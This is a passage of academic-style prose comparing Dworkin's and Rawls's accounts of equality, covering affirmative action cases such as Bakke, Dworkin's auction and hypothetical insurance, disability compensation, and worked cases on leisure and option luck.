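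DeBell concludes that Sweatt's right to equality overrides the community's preferences, whatever kind they are. That is a safer basis for the verdict than Dworkin's distinction, which explains why an unprejudiced official cannot use other people's prejudice as an excuse but doesn't work as a general test of which preferences count.

### Bakke, merit and contempt

The University of California at Davis medical school set aside 16 of its 100 places for disadvantaged minorities. Allan Bakke, a white applicant, failed to get one of the other 84 and sued. Dworkin's "Why Bakke Has No Case", published in The New York Review of Books in November 1977, examines three rights that Bakke's supporters claimed for him.

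One was a right to be judged on merit, but Dworkin replies that no set of abilities counts as merit in the abstract. Quick hands are a merit in a surgeon only because they help the surgeon serve the public. Williams had made a similar point about schools. In 1970 about 2 per cent of American doctors were black, and Dworkin thinks white doctors were unlikely to serve black patients well. He argues that if a black doctor can do some medical job better in those circumstances, being black is a merit for that job too. He distinguishes this claim from the "despicable idea" that one race is worthier than another.

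Another was a right to be judged as an individual, but every admissions procedure relies on generalizations about groups. Davis rejected regular applicants below a certain grade average without an interview, although some of them would have made better doctors than applicants just above the cutoff. Two other medical schools had rejected Bakke because he was 33, reasoning that older students have shorter careers.

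Bakke's lawyer argued mainly that Bakke had a right not to lose a place because of his race alone. Dworkin answers that colour bars and Jewish quotas were wrong because they came from contempt and expressed it, not because people cannot choose their race, since people cannot choose their intelligence or age either. Bakke's rejection neither came from contempt nor expressed it, because most of the students Davis accepted were white, as presumably were most of the people who ran the programme. Cohen's disabled voters are less of a problem for this principle than for the earlier one, because sympathetic voters need not hold anybody in contempt.

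### Is there a right to be judged on individual merit?

John Robertson, a professor at Syracuse University, made the main objection in letters printed in The New York Review of Books in January 1978. He argued that excluding someone by an irrelevant test such as race injures that person's dignity, even if nobody despises that person's group. Bowie's review contains a more formal version of the argument, which holds that each person should be judged solely on merit and that race is irrelevant to merit, so racial preferences violate the ideal of judging by merit. The philosopher Paul Weiss (1978) wanted professional schools to admit only the applicants who showed the most promise in the profession on objective grounds.

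Dworkin agreed with Robertson that denying somebody an advantage for irrelevant reasons treats him with contempt. But relevance, he said, "depends upon fact, not convention". If a new treatment needed physically strong doctors, strength would become relevant to medical school admission. Dworkin said Weiss had assumed what he needed to prove, since supporters of the programmes believed that a profession with more minority members would be more useful.

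This reply succeeds against the claim that the places belong to the highest scorers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action* describes the period's most careful attempt to defend a rule of competence, by the philosopher Alan Goldman. Even Goldman allowed temporary exceptions that would make opportunities more equal. Bowie's argument assumes that race is never relevant to merit, which is the point in dispute.

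The reply is weaker where merit depends on other people's attitudes. Dworkin held that a black doctor was useful partly because black patients would trust her. In postwar Texas, white lawyers were useful to firms because white clients trusted them. If feelings about race can create merit in the first case, they can also create it in the second. Dworkin had conceded that some arguments for minority admissions rely on external preferences, and said that the rest might be strong enough without them. So his account of merit cannot distinguish the two cases by itself. He also needs the principle about contempt to rule out some of the purposes an institution might have.

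Pointing to grade cutoffs also doesn't fully answer the complaint about individual judgement. Louis Schwartz, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, described a white applicant who gives a legal bond to practise in a black community and still cannot compete for the 16 places. Cutoffs show that generalizing is sometimes acceptable, but not that a school may refuse to look at this applicant. Dworkin partly conceded the point in a different case. Martin Staniland had spent fourteen years in African studies, and the State University of New York refused to interview him for a post because he was white. Dworkin wrote that, with so few candidates, it may have been unreasonable not to see him. This suggests a sensible rule, though Dworkin did not state it, that the excuse for judging people by their group gets weaker as it becomes easier to look at their own records.

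Bowie also objected to who gains and who loses from preferential admissions programmes. Suppose a university wrongly rejected 200 black applicants between 1940 and 1960, and makes up for it over the next twenty years by admitting 200 other black applicants in place of 200 better-qualified white ones. The applicants it wronged get nothing, and the white applicants who lose places did nothing wrong. This is a strong objection to such programmes as compensation. But Dworkin defended them as a way to make race matter less in American life, and denied that the disadvantaged applicants they help are entitled to that help. He did not work out what people are owed for their bad luck until 1981, in his theory of equality of resources.

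### What follows for a selection rule

In 1978 the Supreme Court ordered Davis to admit Bakke but let universities count race as one factor among several. Justice Powell, whose opinion was decisive, thought that reserved places denied white applicants individual consideration and that a flexible plan did not. Dworkin, in The New York Review of Books that August, saw no difference in principle. Either device lowers a white applicant's chances, and he might well prefer an unhandicapped run at 84 places to a handicap in the contest for all 100. (The Court effectively ended race-conscious college admissions in 2023.)

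If using a group trait is not wrong in itself, a selector who ignores it must still justify the rule used instead. Dworkin considered a version of the Davis programme that reserved places for poor applicants of any race and filled them by test score. It would have admitted almost no black students, because black applicants scored relatively low even among the poor. Similarly, the number of black students in a year's intake at the school that had rejected Sweatt fell from 31 to four after a federal appeals court struck down its affirmative action plan in 1996, according to The New York Review of Books. The fall does not prove that the new rule was unfair. But a school choosing between the two rules owes equal concern to the applicants who lose under either one, and ignoring race is not enough to show that concern.

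A rule can also ignore race and still put prejudice into effect. Suppose a law firm hires whoever will bring in the most fees, in a city where clients avoid black lawyers. The firm never records anyone's race, but it hires white lawyers. By Dworkin's reasoning about Texas, it fails to treat its black applicants as equals.

Dworkin's argument does not condemn every rule that hurts black people more. In a footnote to the DeFunis essay, he imagines a government that lets unemployment rise to hold down inflation, and employers who then fire black workers first out of prejudice. He says the government's policy may be unjust for other reasons, perhaps Rawls's, but the case for it does not depend on prejudice. At the law firm, by contrast, white applicants look more profitable because clients are prejudiced.

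## Dworkin, 1981: equal resources and insurance against bad luck

Dworkin's essays of the 1970s dealt with what a law school owes the people it turns away, but left open what a society owes someone who is born blind or who has no skill that anybody will pay much for. Dworkin answered that question in the two articles of *What Is Equality?* (1981). He starts from the same distinction between treating people equally and treating them as equals. People with equal incomes get different amounts of satisfaction from life, so a government that wants to treat its citizens as equals has to decide what to make equal.

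Dworkin compares two answers. Under *equality of welfare*, the government transfers resources until no further transfer would make people more equal in how well their lives go, while under *equality of resources*, it does so until no further transfer would make their shares of resources more equal. He rejects equality of welfare in the first article and defends equality of resources in the second.

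### Expensive tastes

Dworkin imagines a rich man writing his will. One of his children is blind, one is a playboy with expensive tastes, one wants a career in politics, one is a poet who needs little, and one is a sculptor who works in costly materials. If he wants their lives to go equally well, he will leave them different amounts, but if he wants them to have equal resources and they are already about equally rich, he may divide the money equally.

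Dworkin admits that equality of welfare has an obvious attraction. Money is only a means, and it seems odd to care whether people have equal bank balances but not about the lives they lead with them. Equality of welfare also explains why the blind child should get more, but it gives more to the playboy for the same reason. Suppose two people have 100 a week each. One enjoys beer at 5 a bottle, the other enjoys only champagne at 45, and each bottle gives its drinker the same pleasure. To make their pleasure equal, the government must take 80 from the beer drinker and give it to the champagne drinker. She can then buy four beers with her remaining 20, and he can buy four bottles of champagne with his 180. Most people would think this unfair, especially if he had taught himself to like champagne. The sculptor and the politician have a better claim to extra money than the playboy and a weaker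 one than the blind child.

A supporter of equal welfare could make an exception for expensive tastes such as champagne. But the natural reason for the exception is that the champagne drinker already has his fair share, which appeals to equality of resources rather than welfare.

Dworkin also argues that welfare is the wrong thing to equalize on any definition. If it means enjoyment, people care about it to different degrees. Of two scholars who value creative work, one may give up far more enjoyment for it than the other, so equalizing their enjoyment leaves them unequal in something they value more. If welfare means how a person judges her life as a whole, that judgment may reflect her philosophy more than her circumstances. In Dworkin's example, Jack and Jill have the same money, health and daily enjoyment, and do about equally well at work. Jill rates her life lower than Jack rates his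 because she is influenced by Nietzsche and thinks an ordinary life is mostly failure, while he thinks any busy life has great value. That difference is no reason to give her some of his money.

Dworkin suggests that we could compare how much each of them can *reasonably* regret. Nobody can reasonably regret lacking supernatural powers or an unfairly large share of the world's wealth. But then we have to know what a fair share is before we can measure anyone's reasonable regret, so equal welfare cannot define a fair share. This is a strong argument against one version of equal welfare, but it does not apply to the version based on enjoyment, against which Dworkin has to rely on the examples of the scholars and the champagne.

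### The auction

Dworkin defines an equal share of resources by imagining people shipwrecked on an uninhabited island who divide up its plentiful and varied resources.

1. They agree that nobody has a prior claim to anything.
2. Each of them gets the same number of clamshells to use as money.
3. An auctioneer offers everything on the island for sale in lots. Anyone may ask for a lot to be split into smaller ones.
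4. The auctioneer adjusts the prices until every lot has a buyer and nothing is left over.
5. If anybody wants to try again with different lots or bids, they run the auction again. It ends when nobody does.

The result has to pass what Dworkin calls the *envy test*, which requires that nobody would rather have someone else's bundle of resources than her own. "Envy" here means only that preference, not the emotion. Dworkin took the test from economics. Hal Varian and Duncan Foley first developed it there, according to an *Editors' Note* to Varian's essay on Dworkin.

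Suppose five castaways each have 100 clamshells to spend on land. Three want only beach, of which there are 6 acres, and two want only hillside, of which there are 20. The beach lovers have 300 clamshells between them, so beach sells for 50 an acre and each gets 2 acres. The hill lovers have 200, so hillside sells for 10 an acre and each gets 10 acres. Nobody would swap, although each hill lover has five times as much land as each beach lover. *Dworkin's Auction* (2022), a set of Pomona College course notes, gives a similar example, in which a tiny Manhattan apartment can equal a large ranch in Wyoming. The price of a thing reflects how much other people wanted it, and Dworkin uses that price to measure how much of the common stock a person has taken. He applies the same reasoning to the champagne drinker, who may have his champagne but must pay for it out of an equal share.

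The envy test alone does not ensure a fair division. The auctioneer could trade everything on the island for a stock of food that one castaway hates and give everyone an identical crate of it. Nobody would prefer another person's crate, but the castaway who hates the food could reasonably complain. Dworkin needs the auction, in which goods can be divided into lots of any size, so that everyone's tastes affect what is on offer.

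The philosopher Joseph Heath (2004) thinks Dworkin misunderstood how auctions work. In *Dworkin's auction*, he argues that there is no conceptual link between an auction and the absence of envy, and that the two go together only under idealized conditions. On Dworkin's island, the same auction would produce envy if one beach lover started with 300 clamshells. If each castaway were instead given 1.2 acres of beach and 4 of hillside, nobody would envy anybody, even without an auction. Envy is prevented when everyone starts with equal clamshells, because anyone could have bought anyone else's bundle. The auction itself prevents waste, since it gives every castaway more of the land she wants than the simple division would.

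Dworkin said that the clamshells had to be equal, so Heath's criticism counts more against the idea that equality requires actual markets, where buyers start with unequal money, know different things and sometimes face a single seller. David Jarrett goes further in *Dworkin's Equality of Resources Beyond Private Property* (June 2026), accepting equality of resources but arguing that common ownership suits it better than private property does. A smaller difficulty is that "an equal share" may not pick out a single division. In a classroom exercise described in Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality* (2014), two different sets of prices both passed the envy test.

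### Brute luck and option luck

After the auction, the castaways farm, trade, gamble and fall ill, and soon some of them would rather have what others have. Dworkin does not object to all of the resulting differences. If one castaway works harder and grows more, the others envy her in his sense only if they would want her crops together with her hours of work.

Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of luck. *Option luck* is the outcome of a deliberate gamble, in which a person took a risk she should have foreseen and could have declined. *Brute luck* is the outcome of any risk that was not such a gamble. Losing at roulette is bad option luck and being born blind is bad brute luck, though Dworkin accepts that the difference is often one of degree. He lets inequalities from option luck stand because if winners had to share with losers, nobody would gamble, and people who like a risky life could not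 have one.

A fair chance to insure against brute luck turns it into option luck. Suppose two homeowners face the same risk of an earthquake and can buy the same cover at the same price. One buys it and the other spends the money on a trip. If an earthquake destroys both houses, only the first owner can rebuild. The earthquake was brute luck for both, but they end up in different positions because one chose to insure and the other didn't.

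In *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, the economist Marc Fleurbaey (2007) doubts that people should bear the losses from bad option luck either. He describes a motorcyclist who takes off his helmet for a moment to feel the wind, crashes just then, and needs an operation he may not be able to afford. The motorcyclist did not choose to crash, and thousands of riders who also took off their helmets got home safely. The economist Julian Le Grand would make everyone who takes the same risk share the cost, so smokers who stay healthy would pay for those who fall ill. That seems better than Dworkin's rule for motorcyclists and smokers but worse for roulette, because it would abolish the game. Dworkin did allow that a society might have special reasons to forbid some ruinous gambles.

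### Insuring people who cannot buy insurance

Nobody can buy insurance against being born blind, because by the time she could buy it she has already been born blind or sighted. Dworkin therefore asks what insurance people would have bought if they had all faced the same risk, had equal money to spend, and had not known who would be unlucky. The government then collects the premiums as taxes and pays the benefits to people who have the condition.

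Here is a constructed example. Of 1,000 people, 10 will have a certain disability. The average person, knowing this but not knowing who the 10 are, would buy cover that pays 20,000 a year. Leaving out administrative costs, the fair premium is the chance of needing the money times the amount:

10/1,000 × 20,000 = 200

So the government taxes everyone 200 a year. That raises 200,000, which is exactly what 10 payments of 20,000 cost. (The 10 pay the tax too, so each is 19,800 better off.)

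The method also sets an upper limit on compensation. Cover of 500,000 a year would cost everyone 5,000, and most people might prefer to keep that money because they are far more likely not to be disabled. Dworkin can therefore justify a large transfer to disabled people without requiring society to spend everything it has on them.

In a later discussion of the same idea, Dworkin described three versions of a disease that strikes some people at forty. *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, by Andrew Williams, who defends Dworkin, and Otsuka, discusses all three. In one version the disease strikes at random, and in another it depends on genes that nobody has tested. People can insure in both cases, and Dworkin thinks the government should make sure that they are able to, at market rates. In the third, everybody knows from the start who will fall ill, so no insurer will cover those people. Dworkin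 argues that this version is similar enough to the others that the victims should get the cover people would have bought if the risk had been equal. The government has to use the average policy because it cannot find out what each person would have chosen.

### Low earning power

Talent is unequal too, but Dworkin refuses to auction it along with the land. *The Slavery of the Not So Talented* (Brown, 2010) explains why. Adrian, unlike Claude, could be a very productive farmer. If Adrian's labour is for sale, others will bid a great deal for it and the vegetables he could grow, so he has to outbid them to keep control of his own time. If he then decides to write "indifferent poetry", he has spent most of his clamshells on a right that brings him little. Claude can buy his own time cheaply. Dworkin calls this the slavery of the talented, and it fails the envy test because Adrian would rather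 be in Claude's position.

Miriam Cohen Christofidis disagrees, arguing in *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) that leaving labour out of the auction creates an inequality between talented and untalented people that an egalitarian cannot justify. Another critic compares Adrian's wish for free time to an expensive taste, which he should pay for like anyone else. Brown answers that a person needs some freedom to choose her work if her life is to be her own, so equal concern already includes that freedom. This seems right to me only if Claude has that freedom too, and Brown criticises Dworkin on this point.

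Dworkin's alternative is a second insurance scheme. The castaways know what incomes people on the island will be able to earn, but not where they will fall in that range. They can insure against being unable to earn an amount they choose.

High cover at a flat premium would bring back the slavery of the talented. Suppose 100 castaways all insure for the top income on the island, which is 1,000. One of them turns out to be able to earn that as a film star, and the other 99 can earn 50 each. The payouts come to 99 × 950, or 94,050, so the premium is 940.50 each. Everybody ends up with 59.50, but the star has to act full time to get it, because no other job would pay her premium. The others gain only 9.50 each from the insurance. Dworkin thinks people would foresee this and choose a lower level of cover, enough for a decent standard of living but less than the average income.

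Dworkin also thinks buyers would prefer a premium that depends on what they actually earn and takes a larger share of a larger income. If the film star becomes a mechanic, her premium falls. As policy, these premiums become what Dworkin called "a fairly steep progressive tax-rate system". Nozick had put income tax on a par with forced labour. Dworkin replies that a tax is just when it copies the insurance people would have bought from an equal starting point.

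The insurer pays the difference between the level of cover and what the policyholder *could* earn. If the cover is 30,000 and she could earn 22,000, she gets 8,000, even if she chooses to work half the week and earns only 11,000. She has to prove that she cannot earn more, for example by showing that she has looked for better work and failed to get it. Some insurers might make her take training first. Dworkin expects people to accept these strict terms because they keep the premium low. The real-world equivalent is a welfare system with interviews, assessments and work requirements.

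Brown objects mainly to the gap between the two sets of rules. In his example, cover is set at the thirtieth income percentile, and the premium is 25, 50 or 75 per cent of income, depending on how much a person earns. Jane could earn at the eightieth percentile. If she takes an easier job, her rate drops from 75 to 50 per cent, and if she works part time and earns at the thirtieth percentile, it drops to 25. John can earn at the thirtieth percentile at most. If he works less, he falls below a decent standard of living and gets nothing, because he could have earned the insured amount.

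"Slavery" is a strong word for John's position, but the scheme protects Jane's choice of work much better than his. Brown argues that people who might turn out to be either of them would care about this and would pay for more generous terms. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the thought experiment how much more they would pay.

### When insurance takes money from the disabled

A more basic objection, which Roemer raised in 1985 and Fleurbaey developed, is that rational people might not insure in the direction Dworkin expects. The following constructed example illustrates this.

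Someone has an even chance of being able-bodied or disabled, and 200 to divide between the two possibilities. If she is able-bodied and has *a*, her welfare is 2√*a*. If she is disabled and has *d*, it is √*d*, because the disability halves what she gets out of any sum of money. A rational insurer chooses the split that makes her expected welfare as high as possible:

½ × 2√*a* + ½ × √*d*, where *a* + *d* = 200

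At the best split, one more unit of money would add the same welfare in either case. That means 1/√*a* = 1/(2√*d*), so *a* = 4*d*. She gives herself 160 if she is able-bodied and 40 if she is disabled.

| Money if able / if disabled | Welfare if able | Welfare if disabled | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 (no insurance) | 20.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| 160 / 40 (her choice) | 25.3 | 6.3 | 15.8 |
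| 40 / 160 (equal welfare) | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 |

A government that copied this policy would take 60 from every disabled person and give it to someone able-bodied. Fleurbaey proves more generally that when an insurance market works perfectly, people who start out identical end up with whatever division produces the largest total welfare. This compensates victims properly if bad luck affects only their property, as a fire does, but if it affects how much they benefit from money, the money goes to whoever benefits more.

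The result depends on the kind of disability. Suppose instead that a disabled person must spend 60 on carers and equipment, and then enjoys the rest as much as anyone. Her welfare is 2√(*d* − 60), and the best split is 70 if able-bodied and 130 if disabled. Insurance now compensates her for the disability, as Dworkin wanted. His scheme works well for disabilities that are expensive to live with and badly for those that make money less useful, but many disabilities do both.

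One way to defend Dworkin is to ban policies that pay out for being healthy. In the first example, this leaves the able-bodied and the disabled with 100 each, which stops the transfer to the able-bodied but gives disabled people no compensation. Replying that welfare was never Dworkin's measure doesn't help, because the disabled person in the example is worse off in resources too. Dworkin counts health and physical powers as resources, and she has less of those and, after the transfer, less money.

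The better defence concerns when to apply the envy test. By 2002 Dworkin was saying that people should be "equally situated with respect to risk", not equally well off after the risks have turned out. Andrew Williams supports this by returning to the auction, where an auctioneer who sells land only in stadium-sized plots is unfair to people who want a tennis court. He argues that a government that forces everyone to have full compensation is unfair in the same way, because it offers insurance in only one size. If everybody would rather have 160 and 40 than 100 and 100, insisting on 100 and 100 overrides everyone's judgement about their own lives.

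Fleurbaey replies that the judgement rests on ignorance. An observer who knew who would be disabled would see that those people were acting against their own interests. He accepts that a risk can be worth taking for its own sake, if people live with it for a while and enjoy having made the choice. That supports Dworkin's view of the disease that begins at forty, since its victims had decades to use the money they did not spend on insurance. It does not support his view of disability from birth, because nobody could have enjoyed the extra money before being born. Fleurbaey compares Dworkin's buyers to souls who take out insurance before they enter their bodies, and his argument is the stronger one on this point. He would rather compare people's situations as if they all had the same tastes and made the same choices, and give priority to whoever would then be worst off, so that the transfer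 still goes to disabled people.

Michael Otsuka's objection is about disabilities that no payment can make up for. Someone who goes blind and collects on her insurance may still prefer the position of a person who can see. If equality of resources requires removing that preference, Otsuka argues, it will sometimes require taking from everyone else until all are about equally miserable. Dworkin thinks this would be irrational and would show nobody equal concern. This is a good reason to apply the test before bad luck occurs.

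But another of Otsuka's cases is harder to dismiss. At first, the only insurance against a terrible mental illness is very expensive and pays for a treatment that barely works. Then somebody discovers a cure, and cheap insurance covers it. Otsuka thinks society has come closer to equality of resources. Dworkin says it has not, since people had an equal chance to insure both before and after. Andrew Williams tries to make Dworkin's answer easier to accept by distinguishing whether a society acts justly, given what it can do, from whether the world is fairer than it was. The cure does not change how justly the society acts, but it may well have made the world fairer.

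### A policy nobody bought

This scheme assumes that the insurance people would have bought can determine what they owe and receive. Yet in the 1970s Dworkin himself had objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. The homeowner who took a trip can't complain about her neighbour's new house because she turned down the insurance, but a woman born blind never made such a choice. In course notes from Pomona College, the teacher grants that the blind woman's bundle might include the risks she hypothetically took, but cannot see how a choice she never made could show that she doesn't want someone else's bundle.

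It cannot show that. The notes for Pomona College (2017) describe hypothetical insurance more modestly, as the closest available thing to a real choice. On that reading, Dworkin doesn't have to say that the woman agreed to anything. Her claim to the money comes from the equal concern the government owes her, and the imaginary market only helps work out the amount. The taxpayers didn't agree either, and their duty to pay comes from that same equal concern.

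This makes the scheme easier to defend, but it also means Dworkin cannot describe her outcome as option luck. Using the average is a further problem, because if she is cautious and would have insured for 60,000 a year, she still gets only the 20,000 that other people would have bought on average.

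## Where Rawls and Dworkin disagree about compensation

Rawls wants institutions that make the worst-off position in society as good as it can be. Dworkin wants taxes and benefits that copy the insurance people would have bought if they had started out equal. Both would tax high incomes and top up low ones, so their disagreement is easiest to see in particular cases. Suppose four people live in a society where the median income is 45,000 a year.

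- Tom is healthy and works full time, but he earns only 20,000 because nobody will pay more for what he can do.
- Ruth has been blind from birth. She does the same job as Tom for the same pay.
- Kai could earn 50,000 but surfs all day and earns nothing.
- Nora staked the money for her training on a fair bet at even odds and lost. Now she does Tom's job too.

All four have less than half the median income, which is one of Rawls's rough tests for who is least advantaged.

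| | Rawls | Dworkin | The premise that divides them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Nothing extra in 1971, perhaps some support later | The cover an average person would have bought against blindness | Whether eyesight is part of a person's share |
| Tom | The best pay the lowest position can have | A top-up to the level people would have insured | Whether to stop at what people would pay for |
| Kai | Support at first, then nothing once leisure counts | Nothing, because he could earn | How to count free time |
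| Nora | The same as Tom | Nothing to make up for the lost bet | Whether her past matters or only her position |

### Ruth and Sen's objection

Ruth and Tom each have an income of 20,000 a year, and they have the same rights. Rawls compares people by their primary goods, so he has to rate them as equally well off. But if Ruth spends 6,000 a year on taxis, software and someone to read to her, she has 14,000 left for everything else, while Tom has 20,000.

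In his 1979 Stanford lecture *Equality of What?*, the economist Amartya Sen objected that the difference principle gives a disabled man neither more nor less on account of his disability. Sen saw an element of "fetishism" in Rawls's measure, because it counts the goods people have and not what the goods do for them. The problem extends beyond a few hard cases, since people's needs also vary with their health, the climate, their working conditions and even their body size.

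Measuring happiness instead would not help. A utilitarian gives more money to whoever gets more happiness from it, so if the disabled man gets half as much from any sum as other people do, he ends up with less. (Dworkin's insurance can produce the same result, as with the buyer who chose 160 if able-bodied and 40 if disabled.) Equalizing happiness helps the man only if he is unhappy. Sen supposes that he has a jolly disposition and "his heart leaps up whenever he sees a rainbow". He still can't get about and still seems to have a claim to help.

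Sen concluded that equality should concern *basic capabilities*, meaning what a person is able to do, such as move around, eat properly and take part in community life. He admitted that somebody has to decide how much each capability counts, and that the answer will vary between cultures.

### Rawls's repair

Rawls had set disability aside partly because he worried that hard cases distract people by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen replied that leaving disabilities out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. May (1995) reports in *Equality, Resources and Primary Goods* that Sen later corrected himself, accepting that Rawls had postponed the question rather than dismissed it. But Sen still thought that no theory of justice could sensibly postpone something so common.

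Rawls gave his last answer in *Justice as Fairness* (2001), a restatement of his theory. He argues that the list of primary goods already depends on capabilities, because it names what people need to be "normal and fully cooperating members of society over a complete life". The basic liberties, for example, are on the list because citizens need them to develop a sense of justice and to work out what they want from life.

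Rawls then extends his account to medical care. Illness or an accident can temporarily push people below the level of a cooperating member of society. Legislators know how common each illness is and what treatment costs, so they can include health care in the minimum that everyone can expect. Two citizens then have the same prospects in advance, though one may later need a great deal of treatment and the other none. Spending on care should stop when more would lower the overall prospects of the least advantaged. Treatment that returns people to normal life is urgent, while cosmetic medicine is generally not a need.

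This works better for a broken leg than for Ruth's blindness. It is meant for people who fall below the minimum temporarily, and she has been blind all her life. She also works and votes, so she seems to be above the minimum. Above it, Rawls makes no adjustment for differences in ability beyond giving everyone a fair chance to train and use the abilities they have. Rawls thinks society obviously has duties to people so severely disabled that they can never cooperate in his sense, but he does not know how much those duties weigh against other claims, or whether his theory can be extended to cover them. He was willing to consider adding a plausible view of such cases if Sen could work one out.

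The best Rawlsian case for helping Ruth is probably that she needs the help to have fair opportunity, since Rawls justifies medical care partly on that ground. This would justify paying for the software she uses at work, but it is less clear that it would justify paying for the taxi she takes to visit a friend.

Dworkin can handle this case more easily than Rawls because he doesn't have to decide first whether Ruth is normal. He counts physical powers as resources, so Ruth has a smaller share than Tom, and the government owes her the average insurance cover people would have bought. Whether that is enough depends on how much they would have bought.

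### Tom, cost and judgement

Tom has no disability, but his skills earn little on the market. Rawls's difference principle raises the pay of his position as high as possible. Dworkin would top up Tom's wage only to the income that people would have insured for. If that income is 30,000, Tom gets 10,000 on top of his wage, even if the economy could support a larger payment.

In 1981, as May notes, Dworkin thought it impossible to say in advance whether his theory or Rawls's would leave people more equal in primary goods. One possible reason is that Dworkin's scheme doesn't compensate people who could earn more, which leaves more money for people who cannot.

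Dworkin also gives Tom and Ruth separate insurance policies because he thinks talents shape people's ambitions more deeply than disabilities do. Reich (2014), in *Equality of Resources*, disagrees and would have people buy both kinds of insurance without knowing anything about themselves. Reich's objection seems right about Ruth, who has presumably planned her life around being blind as much as a pianist plans around a gift for music.

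Andrew Williams, in his exchange with Otsuka, compares Rawls and Dworkin on two problems in deciding how much to spend on helping the less fortunate. The problem of *cost* arises if the worst off have absolute priority, because then the smallest benefit to them justifies any loss to everyone else. A government can avoid this by giving them only some priority, but it then faces the problem of *judgement*, since it has to say how much priority they get and why.

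Rawls keeps absolute priority for the worst off in income and wealth, where he expects that a just society will rarely have to choose between a tiny gain for them and a huge loss for people who are better off. For illness he relaxes this priority and lets legislators weigh health care against schools, pensions and defence. That deals with cost fairly well but leaves a lot to judgement. Williams compares a medical condition that prevents someone from working with one that makes her infertile. Rawls's phrase "normal cooperating member of society" is too vague to settle whether the infertile woman falls short of it, and two sensible legislators could disagree.

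For Dworkin, compensation depends on what insurance people would buy in an imaginary market, given their preferences and the price. If hardly anyone would pay the premium to cover a certain treatment, the government needn't provide it, however badly off the patients are. Williams thinks this approach relies less on judgement, assuming someone can estimate how that market would work.

Under Dworkin's approach, an official has to estimate the average insurance policy people would buy against blindness, which means guessing how cautious they would be and how much worse off they think blindness would make them. Rawls's legislators do something similar when they balance the claims of childhood, illness and old age as if one person were going to live through all of them. Dworkin's question is more definite than Rawls's, and survey data or real insurance markets might help to answer it, but officials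 would still have to use judgement.

### Kai and the value of free time

Rawls's original list of primary goods left out leisure, as the economist Richard Musgrave pointed out in 1974. Because Kai has no income, he appeared to be among the least advantaged, and people who work appeared to owe him support. A skilled worker who made 20,000 in twenty hours a week also counted as no better off than an unskilled worker who needed sixty hours to make the same amount.

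The philosopher Will Kymlicka made a similar objection using the example of a gardener and a tennis player who start with equal talents and resources. The gardener works and becomes richer, while the tennis player spends the time playing. In Kymlicka's view, taxing the gardener to support the tennis player would create unfairness where there was none.

Rawls suggests counting free time as a primary good. If a standard working day is eight hours, a full-time worker has sixteen hours free, while Kai, who doesn't work, has twenty-four. Rawls treats the extra eight hours as worth the same as all the primary goods on the index that the least advantaged full-time worker has. If that worker ends up with 30,000 after taxes and benefits, Kai's extra free time also counts as 30,000, and nobody owes him anything. Rawls had already written in *The priority of right and ideas of the good* (1988) that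 people who surf all day off Malibu "must find a way to support themselves".

May objects that somebody who plays chess all day because there are no jobs has as much free time as Kai, and so counts as just as well off on this measure. Rawls partly anticipates this by saying that a society that counts leisure must make sure worthwhile work is available. Where it isn't, the measure gives the wrong result. May's simpler alternative is for legislators to restrict benefits to people who are unable to find work and leave the list of primary goods unchanged.

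That is close to Dworkin's rule, which is based on what a person could earn. Kai could earn 50,000 and so gets nothing, while the chess player gets support if he can show he has looked for a job. Dworkin's theory distinguishes the two cases from the start, whereas Rawls has to add something to his theory to do so. His reason for the addition is that everyone should do a share of society's work.

### Nora and the complaint about groups

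Tom and Nora do the same job for the same low wage. They differ only in that Nora once had the money to train for something better and gambled it away. Rawls accepts that the result of a fair bet is fair, so nobody has to give her the money back. But the difference principle sets the terms of the position she now holds, and those terms are the same for her as for Tom. Dworkin would compensate Tom for his low wage, which is brute luck, but would not compensate Nora for her loss, which is option luck.

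Dworkin complained in 1981 that the difference principle is not fine-grained enough. It is based on how the worst-off economic group is doing, and takes no account of how each member came to be there or whether some of them are also disabled. Yet he thought equality concerns what each individual is owed. He also asked why only the group at the bottom should count, when a small gain for it might mean a heavy loss for people who are almost as poor.

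Pomona College's *More Dworkin*, a set of course notes, attributes Rawls's position to his belief that natural and social influences beyond our control form all our tastes and choices, so nobody deserves more for ambition or for taking risks. This can't be the whole explanation, because Rawls refuses extra income to people with expensive tastes on the grounds that they are responsible for their own aims.

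A better reply is that institutions cannot examine each person's life. *Sovereign Virtue*, First Things' review of Dworkin's later book, observes that nobody can tell how much of a person's income comes from talent and how much from ambition. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whom May quotes, holds that limits on what people can know are part of the setting in which questions of justice arise. He denies that working within those limits is a regrettable compromise with an ideal that better-informed officials could follow.

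May also argues that institutions *should* not try. Dworkin has to separate what belongs to a person, such as her ambitions, from her circumstances, such as her talents. Citizens of different religions and philosophies will disagree about where to draw that line, and a government that enforced one answer would be taking sides in a dispute it should stay out of.

Some of this reply applies to Dworkin less than it seems to, because he relies on insurance and average cover precisely because he agrees that officials can't look into each life. A Rawlsian government that follows May's advice about Kai will have to check whether he is looking for work, so both theories involve some inspection. The reply is strongest in Nora's case, because a benefits office that asked every low-paid worker how she came to miss her training would be intrusive and often wrong.

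The two views can be partly combined. Society could let Nora's bet put her in the lowest position and still make that position as good as it can be. She would be poorer than if she had trained, but not destitute.

### Three conflicts for anyone who selects people

Both philosophers deny that anybody deserves the talents she was born with, but they disagree about the role talent should play in selection. Under Rawls's fair opportunity, equally talented people have a claim to equal prospects. A gifted child of poor parents can complain if a college admits richer applicants who are no more gifted, while Tom can complain only about how little the lowest jobs pay. Dworkin argued against DeFunis that talent gives an applicant no claim to a place.

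Past choices are harder for a selector to handle. Suppose Nora applies for a loan to retrain, having missed payments on an earlier one because of her bet, and another applicant with an identical credit record missed the same payments because she fell ill. A lender following Dworkin's distinction would have to ask why each failed to pay. Rawls would let the lender go by the record if the surrounding institutions were just, because then people can expect to live with the results of fair rules. If the institutions are unjust, the record may partly reflect an unfair start, and his theory gives no rule for how far the lender should discount it.

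Finally, a selector has to decide whether to look at groups or individuals. Rawls judges institutions by the prospects of a representative person in each position. A college could improve the prospects of poor children by reserving places for them, but that would do nothing for Ruth if her parents were rich. Dworkin starts from the concern the college owes each applicant, so he has to consider what its rule does to Ruth. But equal concern does not always require judging each person separately, and he defended admissions rules that sorted applicants by race and grades.

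## Choice and circumstance: theories and criticisms after 1989

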